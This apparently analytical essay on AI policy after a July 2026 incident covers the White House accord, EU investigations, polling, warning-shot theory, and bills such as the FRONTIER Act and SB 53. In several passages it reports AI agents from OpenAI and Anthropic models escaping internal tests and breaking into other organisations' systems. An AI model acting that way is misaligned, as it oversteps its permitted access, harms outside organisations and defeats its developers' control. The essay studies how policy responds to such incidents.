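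The statement could attract so many people because it left the difficult choices open. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response to a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to design the tools voluntarily before the government stepped in. Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that warns of human extinction from AI, complained that the statement understated the danger, but Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said rival companies' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

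### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump signed an accord on AI safety with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies' voluntary commitments cover internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

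The accord set no dates. The administration's AI task force adopted a charter in October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), and later met the six companies to agree on deadlines. The White House announced the deadlines on 3 December (Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*; Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

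By 31 December 2026, each company must form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum standards for those controls and should aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet every December deadline before an auditor had examined any of its models.

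No law penalises a company for missing a date. The government can pressure companies in other ways, as it did with export controls earlier in the year, and breaking a public promise to the president would be embarrassing.

The accord continues the voluntary approach of the June order, so the intrusion may have had little influence on it. But the June order calls for reviews of models that are about to go on sale, while the accord also covers how a company controls its models internally. The July intrusion involved models in an internal test, so in that respect the accord seems to address the problem more directly than the Kill Switch Act, which would have legal force but does not cover tests.

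### Europe's planned investigations

The European Union could respond without passing a new law. Its AI Act already required developers to meet rules on transparency and reducing risk. From 2 August, 12 days after OpenAI's disclosure, the act also allowed the European Commission to investigate developers and fine them up to 3 percent of yearly sales.

In October, the Commission sent requests for information to OpenAI and to Anthropic, which had disclosed that its Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing. Euronews described this as the first test of how the EU would enforce its AI rules (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip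 to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

The AI Act may not cover the incidents, because it exempts research and both companies' models got out during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. But lawyers had already disputed how far the Act extends, Constantin (2026) reported in October in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Legislators on both sides of the Atlantic seem to have assumed that the danger begins when a company offers a model to customers, but the July intrusion happened before that.

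### Whether public opinion moved

Few pollsters asked the same question before and after OpenAI disclosed the intrusion on 21 July, so it is hard to tell whether the intrusion changed opinion. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's second survey, in which 68 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, ended on 19 July. The intrusion therefore did not cause the sharp rise in opposition to data centres between Annenberg's two surveys.

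Annenberg's figures are still useful as a baseline. Two separate samples of about 1,320 people each can easily differ by three or four percentage points by chance. A later survey would have to find at least 72 percent saying "too little" before the intrusion, or anything else, became a likely explanation for the rise.

In The Argument's June poll, 27 percent of respondents thought human extinction likely, and in Quinnipiac University's September poll, 73 percent were concerned about human survival. These figures do not show that anyone changed their mind, because a person can be concerned about something, such as a house fire, without thinking it likely.

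Gallup did repeat its question about the country's most important problem, and the share naming computers or technology stayed at 1 percent or less. One percent of a 1,000-person poll is about ten respondents, so even a doubling of concern could be hard to detect. A surge like the one in concern about the economy in 2008 would have been obvious.

Support for specific rules, such as making companies publish safety tests, was already so high in June that it had little room to grow.

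The closest evidence on how people react to the intrusion is Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). The research firm held focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women used dials to record their reactions as they listened to messages about AI. In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, participants heard an argument that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

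For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the company leaders' warnings with a simple account of the intrusion. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" among participants, who no longer dismissed future dangers as implausible scaremongering. Many were horrified, and several compared the intrusion to films such as *The Terminator*.

Engagious reported neither the number of participants nor their scores, which weakens the comparison. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, replacing a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, and openly admitting that the risks sound like science fiction. Either change could have helped. Both rounds took place after 21 July, so the comparison tests the effect of telling people about the intrusion, not whether public opinion had changed. Engagious was looking for a persuasive case for safety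 rules and described the arguments in its opposing script as weak, so an AI company's advertising might be more persuasive.

Most participants had not heard of the intrusion before their session, which is unusual for a focusing event. Members of Congress had a bill ready two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but many voters apparently still had not heard of the intrusion weeks later.

In the first round, participants supported six specific policies, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The account of the intrusion therefore seems to have made the danger more believable, but support did not depend on it. It may help campaigners mainly by persuading people to care more about rules they already favour. Conservatives accepted particular measures, such as compulsory reporting of incidents, more readily than "more regulation". Some conservative men worried that China would not restrain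 itself if the United States did, and most of them supported a binding international agreement.

### The dispute over warning shots

Many people in AI policy had expected a warning shot to make rules possible. They argue that voters and politicians will find a catastrophe too abstract to act on until AI causes some real harm. The Option Space, a newsletter on international AI policy, uses the political scientist John Kingdon's theory of policy change to explain when this might work. In Kingdon's account, major change becomes possible when people recognise a problem, experts have a workable solution and the politics are favourable at the same time.

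The July intrusion met the first condition among legislators, and the Kill Switch Act partly met the second. The third was missing in Congress, which was divided and about to face an election. The newsletter describes a similar result after ChatGPT was released in November 2022 and gained 100 million users in two months. Several governments set up AI safety institutes, but the international declarations that followed were not binding.

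Before the intrusion, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht doubted in *Against Wake-Up Calls* that such events would help much. He argued that near-misses rarely count in politics. A model that almost helps someone make a weapon will appear in experts' presentations but not in national headlines. Harm may also build gradually, without a single shocking event, as when firms hire slightly fewer people each year. The July intrusion was more than a near-miss, because the agents did break into other companies' systems, but most of Engagious' participants had still missed it.

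Leicht also argues that people may not recognise an AI disaster as one. After a large cyberattack, people would notice the blackouts first, and investigators might discover AI's part in the attack only after public interest had faded. Governments would then tighten computer security without regulating AI models. The July intrusion partly supports this concern. According to Nolan, Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion, and reported it to the police, days before OpenAI connected it to its own test. The public learned the cause because OpenAI announced it, which a criminal group would have no reason to do.

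A third danger is that an incident leads to the wrong rules. Leicht compares this to France's response to German rearmament in the 1930s, when it built the Maginot Line, a chain of border fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. A panic over a fake video, for instance, might lead legislators to regulate fake videos and neglect more serious dangers. The Kill Switch Act at least concerns loss of control, but it leaves out tests, which is a mistake of the kind Leicht describes.

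Leicht's essay relies on reasoning and a few examples, so it shows how warning shots can fail but not how often. He accepts that they can help if people prepare for them, and suggests investing in ways to quickly identify AI's role in a disaster. He also wants campaigners to build alliances with groups, such as unions, that worry about other harms. Engagious' successful script similarly started with jobs, data centres and harm to children before turning to catastrophe.

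Governments might also need less of a shock to act on AI than on smoke or ozone, because an AI catastrophe could kill politicians along with everyone else. Governments took nuclear weapons seriously before any had exploded. But pandemics threaten politicians too, and The Option Space notes that the SARS outbreak in 2003 and the Ebola outbreak in 2014 led to no new binding treaty.

### What earlier disasters led to

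The Option Space compared several crises to find out when they lead to international agreements. In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released very little radiation, but about 140,000 people left the area, and American regulators reformed their rules on training and emergency planning. Other countries studied the accident, but they signed no treaty because the harm did not cross a border.

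The explosion at Chernobyl in 1986 spread radioactive fallout across Europe. Within five months, governments had agreed on two binding conventions, one on warning other countries about nuclear accidents and one on helping them. They could move quickly because the International Atomic Energy Agency already had experts, lawyers and members from both sides of the Cold War. But having an agency was not enough to produce a binding agreement after the Fukushima accident of 2011, which had the same maximum severity rating and led only to a non-binding plan.

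The discovery of the ozone hole led to the Montreal Protocol partly because negotiators had already done years of preparatory work. Covid-19 killed far more people than any of these events, yet the treaty that followed took more than three years to negotiate, has no direct means of enforcement and does not include the United States. Disputes over the virus's origin made cooperation harder.

From these cases, The Option Space identifies five conditions that make an agreement more likely: an existing international institution, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, governments whose interests align, and a solution that is ready to use. After the July intrusion, the cause was clear. No international AI body had powers and expertise like the nuclear agency's, and in October the Commission was still asking whether the breaches had affected any organisation in the EU. The United States and China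 were competing to lead the field, and "Pacing the Frontier" said the tools for slowing development did not exist.

Five conditions drawn from a handful of famous cases are a rough guide at best. According to the newsletter, they overlap and depend on politics that nobody can predict. The newsletter also shows that a crisis can have results much later. After Three Mile Island, the American nuclear industry created an institute that inspected plants in detail and compared their performance, which put managers under pressure from their peers. After Chernobyl, nuclear operators around the world copied it.

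The White House accord could develop similarly, since it also relies on companies' cooperation. But each AI company hires its own auditor, and the deadlines do not require companies to share the results. Without a way to compare results, a careless company would face little pressure from its peers.

### When incidents become routine

Even if the first incident alarms people, later ones may not. Leicht argues that the first shock has the greatest effect because afterwards politicians have positions to defend and laws already drafted. Familiarity may also make a danger seem smaller, as London's fog and the big problem paradox suggest.

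It is too early to see this effect with AI. Anthropic's disclosure followed OpenAI's within two weeks, and Gottheimer cited both companies' incidents as proof that mandatory rules were necessary. The Commission also questioned both companies. A second incident so soon after the first made it harder to dismiss either as a fluke, so repetition may at first strengthen the case for rules.

The incident could later weaken the case for precaution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each escape by an AI agent has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster. The chance of a disaster in a given year is then about 2 percent with two escapes and about 18 percent with 20. But about 82 percent of years with 20 escapes would pass without a disaster, and each would give people 20 more examples of escapes that did little harm.

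## Keeping AI rules in force while the harm is unseen

If each harmless escape makes the next one seem less alarming, any rule governments adopt because of the July 2026 intrusion will have to survive years in which nothing terrible happens. The American limit on soot outlasted public interest mainly because the law left officials little room to drop it. AI laws and bills use five devices that might also help rules last. They make companies measure and report dangers, define in advance what triggers a duty, give decisions to unelected officials, set legal deadlines, and put the costs on a few large firms.

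The table shows where the main laws and bills stood in early December 2026. "General-purpose models" is the EU's term for AI that can do many different tasks.

| Law or bill | Status | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 | Developers must assess and reduce serious risks |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Duties for AI in areas such as hiring and credit |
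| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety plans, incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Passed the legislature by June 2026 | Similar, with outside audits |
| FRONTIER Act (US House) | Not passed | Audits, incident reports and emergency orders; overrides state laws |
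| SAFE AI Act (US House) | Outline only | Similar duties; lets states go further |
| Senate draft | Under negotiation in September 2026 | Power to block unsafe models; overrides state laws |

### Measuring and publishing

Pollution monitors turned something people could not see into a figure outsiders could check. California's SB 53 is meant to do this for frontier AI. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. They must also report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or sooner if someone is in imminent danger, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

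The public will see little of those incident reports. They are exempt from public records requests, and even the versions sent to the governor and legislators may be redacted (CalMatters, 2025). From 2027, the state must publish an anonymised yearly summary. Some secrecy is sensible, because a full account of how a model broke into a computer system could help the next attacker. But air monitors at American embassies seem to have reduced pollution by embarrassing host governments, and confidential reports can't create that kind of pressure.

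Incident counts can also mislead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one company's agents escape 20 times a year and it detects 18 of the escapes, while a careless rival's agents escape 60 times and it detects 12. The careless company would report fewer incidents despite having more escapes. The counts are useful only if somebody checks how hard each company looks for escapes.

California has no routine way of checking whether AI companies comply with its safety law, SB 53. Enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). In an early example from February 2026, a watchdog called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its model GPT-5.3 Codex without following its own safety plan. OpenAI denied it, and the attorney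 general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, Fortune (2026) reported. The watchdog's founder, Tyler Johnston, said companies need only "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

Outside audits would help. Of the three state measures, only the Illinois one requires them, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to undergo a yearly audit and publish a redacted version of the result. The very largest would also have to give a licensed outside body access to unredacted records at any time. Each company would choose its own auditor, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. To address this, the bill would have a congressional watchdog report every year on whether the auditors remain independent of the industry.

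### Thresholds set in advance

When a rule takes effect automatically at a set threshold, officials don't have to justify it when the danger looks least convincing. For this reason, European regulators at first wanted an automatic capital buffer for banks. AI legislators have mostly based their thresholds on the amount of computation used to train a model, because companies can measure it before anyone knows what the model can do.

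The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out three tiers, each of which also carries the duties of the one above it in the table.

| Tier | Who is in it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Report on each new frontier model, report serious incidents |
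| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit, register with the government |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending | Continuous assessment by a licensed outside body |

The amount of computation used to train a model is only a rough guide to its danger, and it becomes less reliable as developers learn to get the same abilities from less computation. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability halves every year. A model that takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁶ in two years. After that, a company could train an equally capable model without having to publish a report on it.

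According to the summary, the bill would let the official in charge raise the thresholds but does not mention lowering them. Raising them would make sense if only the largest models were dangerous, since it would release smaller companies from the rules as computation becomes cheaper, but it would not address a model that costs little to train and has dangerous abilities. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, recommended that lawmakers provide for both changing the thresholds and replacing the measure.

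Under SB 53, each developer decides in its safety plan what level of danger calls for more protection, and can later revise the plan. A developer could therefore comply by promising little. The FRONTIER Act would set minimum requirements for these plans.

### Officials who do not face election

The European Commission can enforce the AI Act without asking voters or a parliament for permission each time. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the Commission's AI Office can demand documents from a company, then examine its model, including the source code, and finally order the company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3 percent would be more than €9 billion.

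These powers are useful only if the AI Office uses them. In Edge and Liang's count, only about a quarter of the countries that had set up a countercyclical buffer for banks had ever activated it. The Commission has at least begun to use its powers, sending information requests to more than 30 AI companies by late August, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). But it prefers to start with talks, its "first tool of choice" according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Staff are also scarce. Christoph cites a report that recommended at least 160 people for this supervision by 2030 and judged the planned numbers inadequate.

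The American bill would give its powers to an official much closer to elected politicians. The Secretary of Commerce, who serves the president, would appoint the under secretary in charge, so the next election could change who enforces the rules and how strictly.

The FRONTIER Act would also make restrictions lapse by default. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk for 45 days under a provisional order, then for 90 days under a final one. Each renewal would last another 90 days and require a new written finding, so restricting a model for a year would take three renewals. The suspension itself might prevent any new sign of danger. By contrast, the ozone treaty's controls stay in place unless members vote to change them.

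Expiry does protect a company from a lasting ban based on a mistake, and the government would have to justify each order at a hearing if the company asked for one. The bill has one clear advantage over the AI Kill Switch Act, which exempts tests. The bill would let the Secretary restrict a model that a company uses only internally, and it would require companies to report loss of control. It could therefore cover events like the July intrusion if the models were above the threshold.

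### Deadlines

Courts can also enforce legal deadlines. Under the soot limit, a court has told the EPA when it must name the areas with too much pollution. The FRONTIER Act would give its under secretary 180 days to write each of three sets of rules, on safety frameworks, on licensing auditors, and on which changes to a model or framework count as significant. If officials miss a deadline, a court can order them to finish the rules, but it cannot make them write strong ones.

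Legislators can also postpone rules before they apply. The EU's rules for high-risk uses of AI were due to apply on 2 August 2026. In May, negotiators agreed on amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which Parliament and the member states approved in June, according to Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI*. The amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). Companies now have until December 2027 to comply for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Commission wanted the delay because the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

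The same package added a ban on AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the law firm Garrigues. A woman who finds a fake image of herself knows that she has been harmed, while a rejected job applicant rarely learns that software made the decision, let alone that it was biased. So legislators acted within months on a harm with identifiable victims and gave companies at least another 16 months to address a diffuse one. The difference is partly practical, because a ban needs no technical standards. The delay also did not affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, whose worst dangers are the least visible.

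An expiry date can weaken a rule. The reporting and audit duties in the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have expired after three years. Supporters would then have had to win a second vote to keep them, perhaps after three uneventful years, while opponents would only have had to stall, which is easy in Congress. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

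### Costs that voters do not see

Rules for frontier AI impose direct costs on very few companies. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, stressed that it applies to a "handful of companies". Customers may eventually pay some of the cost, but they won't see it as a separate charge.

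Kolcava, Smith and Bernauer (2025), in *Voter perceptions and the politics of hidden costs*, tested how voters respond to rules like this for supply chains. Several governments now require companies to report on working and environmental conditions at their foreign suppliers, and companies can pass on the cost through higher prices. In late 2021, the researchers surveyed 24,003 people in 12 rich countries, each of whom read one of three versions of such a rule. The weakest applied only to very large companies, kept their reports confidential and gave the government no power to act. The stricter versions covered more companies, required more disclosure and had stronger enforcement.

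Participants then rated the likely effects on seven-point scales. From the weakest version to the strictest, the expected improvement in consumers' knowledge rose by 1.04 points and the expected improvement in production by 0.85, while expected costs rose by only 0.36 for companies and 0.32 for consumers. In a linked experiment, 46 percent supported the weakest version, 72 percent the middle one and 66 percent the strictest. Supporters and opponents of the two stricter versions expected almost the same costs and disagreed mainly about the benefits.

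People gave some weight to costs, since the strictest version was less popular than the middle one. The study had no version with an obvious cost, such as a tax, so it cannot show how much support a rule gains because its cost is hidden. Still, its results fit the AI polls, in which large majorities want companies to pay for safety tests. The results also suggest that campaigners gain more by explaining what a rule would achieve than by arguing that it is cheap.

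Hidden costs may leave a rule with wide but shallow support. Germany adopted a supply chain law after a petition with more than 200,000 signatures, but by December 2024 conservatives and liberals in its parliament were calling to abandon it, and the chancellor wanted to cut burdensome regulation. Kolcava and colleagues connect this opposition to worries about the economy. One can also object to hidden costs on principle, because voters who do not know what a rule costs them have not really agreed to pay.

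Penalties are another weak point. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. That is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for the smallest company its main duties cover, and a far smaller share for the leading companies. The EU's maximum fine for a company of that smallest size would be more than $15 million. The FRONTIER Act would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, so the total would grow for as long as a company refused to comply.

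### Federal bills and state laws

If Olson is right, a few companies with large stakes will organise, and they can ask, for example, for a single national rule to replace stricter state ones. The June draft would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would override only state duties aimed at catastrophic risk, and its summary names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. States could still regulate how people use AI and protect children.

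A national rule would spare companies from meeting several sets of requirements and would protect people in states without an AI law. But everything would then depend on one federal office, and if its head lost interest, no state could fill the gap. Some protection might also lapse before its replacement was ready, because the new rules on frameworks and auditors would take at least several months to write.

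The Senate draft would also override state laws, and in return it would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer took the opposite view of state laws in November, when they published the outline of the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*), and Maloy, a Republican from Utah, also wanted to leave room for states. Federal clean air law similarly sets a floor for most states' limits on factories and power plants.

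### Whether to wait for proof

Many opponents of early AI rules accept that AI might be dangerous but want evidence before governments act. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, saying policy must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe mean little because there are no past cases to check them against.

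Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that waiting will not produce the evidence. Companies control most of it and have reasons to keep it private. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users, and the company never published a report explaining why. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers their engineers notice, because the documents can cause the company to lose in court. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries also called for more research to delay rules.

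A clean record can also be poor evidence of safety, as it is for banks during a boom. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on the tenth.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process rules, including requirements to register models, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. By their count, the EU had nine fully in place in February 2025 and the United States had one.

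The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued in a 2024 article that only "highly committal" policies need strong evidence, and they called for incident reporting, though they did not say that governments should require it. Casper and colleagues criticise the article and also object that five of its authors had industry ties it did not disclose. Those ties are a reason to read the argument carefully, but they do not refute it.

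Some of the same people then worked on the California report, which takes a middle position. It would count predictions, simulations and the history of other technologies as evidence, along with harms that have already occurred. It recommends a "trust but verify" approach with more disclosure, outside evaluation and reporting of harm. Three months after the report came out, Newsom signed SB 53, which is almost entirely a process law.

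The case for process rules is limited by their fixed costs, which weigh more on small companies. Casper and colleagues call the cost of some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" beside the risks. But if compliance costs $10 million a year, it takes 0.2 percent of revenue at a company with $5 billion in revenue and 20 percent at one with $50 million. The FRONTIER Act's tiers mostly avoid this problem, but the bill also tells developers to follow widely accepted industry practice, which the largest companies largely decide.

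Early rules can also target the wrong thing, as a computation threshold may. The California report warns that early choices are hard to undo and gives this as a reason to build safety in from the start, but it is equally a reason to choose carefully. The ozone treaty left room for both early action and careful choice, since its members could tighten it later.

Reports alone don't reduce danger. Air pollution did not fall in Chinese cities when the monitors arrived, and a government could collect incident reports for years without acting on them. Whether it is wise to wait for more evidence before regulating depends mainly on whether that evidence would appear without a legal requirement and whether the harm could be reversed. Companies' internal tests do not become public by default, and a catastrophe may be irreversible, so the case for delaying reporting duties is weak. The case for delaying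 a ban on a whole class of models is stronger, because a ban would cause large losses if the danger turned out to be small.

### Precaution has risks too

Cass Sunstein raised a more general objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that a government can do nothing at all if it must avoid any action that might cause serious harm, because the precaution might cause harm as well. For example, a country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. The precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

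For AI, the overlooked risks might include a delayed medical treatment or a security flaw that a stronger model would have found before an attacker did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule delays by three months a treatment that would save 10,000 lives a year. The delay would lead to 2,500 deaths. Counting only deaths, the rule is worth having if it lowers the chance of a disaster that would kill a million people by more than one in 400. Nobody can measure a change that small, so people with different hunches will reach opposite conclusions about the rule. The same problem affects the FRONTIER Act, which treats a model's safeguards as adequate if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Sunstein's objection supports that standard over one that ignores costs, as the Clean Air Act does, but applying it requires estimating probabilities that Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody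 can estimate.

Sunstein rejected some kinds of precaution but allowed for special care where the worst outcome would be catastrophic and nobody can say how likely it is, as long as the government also weighs the precaution's downsides.

Kuran and Sunstein explained in 1999 how alarm about a minor risk can reinforce itself. A vivid case makes a danger easy to imagine, so people talk about it. Others hear them and assume that so many worried people must know something. Doubters keep quiet to avoid seeming callous, which makes agreement look wider than it is. Politicians then respond to a consensus that may rest on one or two original reports. Kuran and Sunstein wanted institutions that could resist such surges, for example through expert review of the claims behind a rule. Insulating officials from political pressure is therefore useful during a panic as well as in years when the public is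 not alarmed.

Public opinion on AI shows few signs of such a surge, since AI remains a low priority and many people seem to have missed the July intrusion. The pattern is more plausible among AI researchers, who know one another and can see who has signed a statement. But they also have the best access to the evidence, and signing a call for restraint can be awkward for those whose employers are racing to build the technology.

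### Present harms or catastrophe

Campaigners for AI rules disagree about whether to stress harms that people already see, such as lost jobs and noisy data centres, or a possible catastrophe. Some worry that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). Reading about catastrophic risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern.

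That evidence, like Engagious' focus groups and the local votes against data centres, suggests that campaigns do better to open with present harms. But a campaign that relies on present harms may win laws that, like the data centre restrictions, leave the most dangerous models untested, while one that relies on warnings of catastrophe loses credibility each year that no catastrophe happens.

Incident reporting, audits and whistleblower protection could serve both aims if lawmakers defined incidents broadly enough, but current bills mostly treat the aims separately. The FRONTIER Act requires reports only of incidents connected with catastrophic risk, which it defines as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single event. It would not require a report if a chatbot harmed 50 teenagers in 50 different towns.
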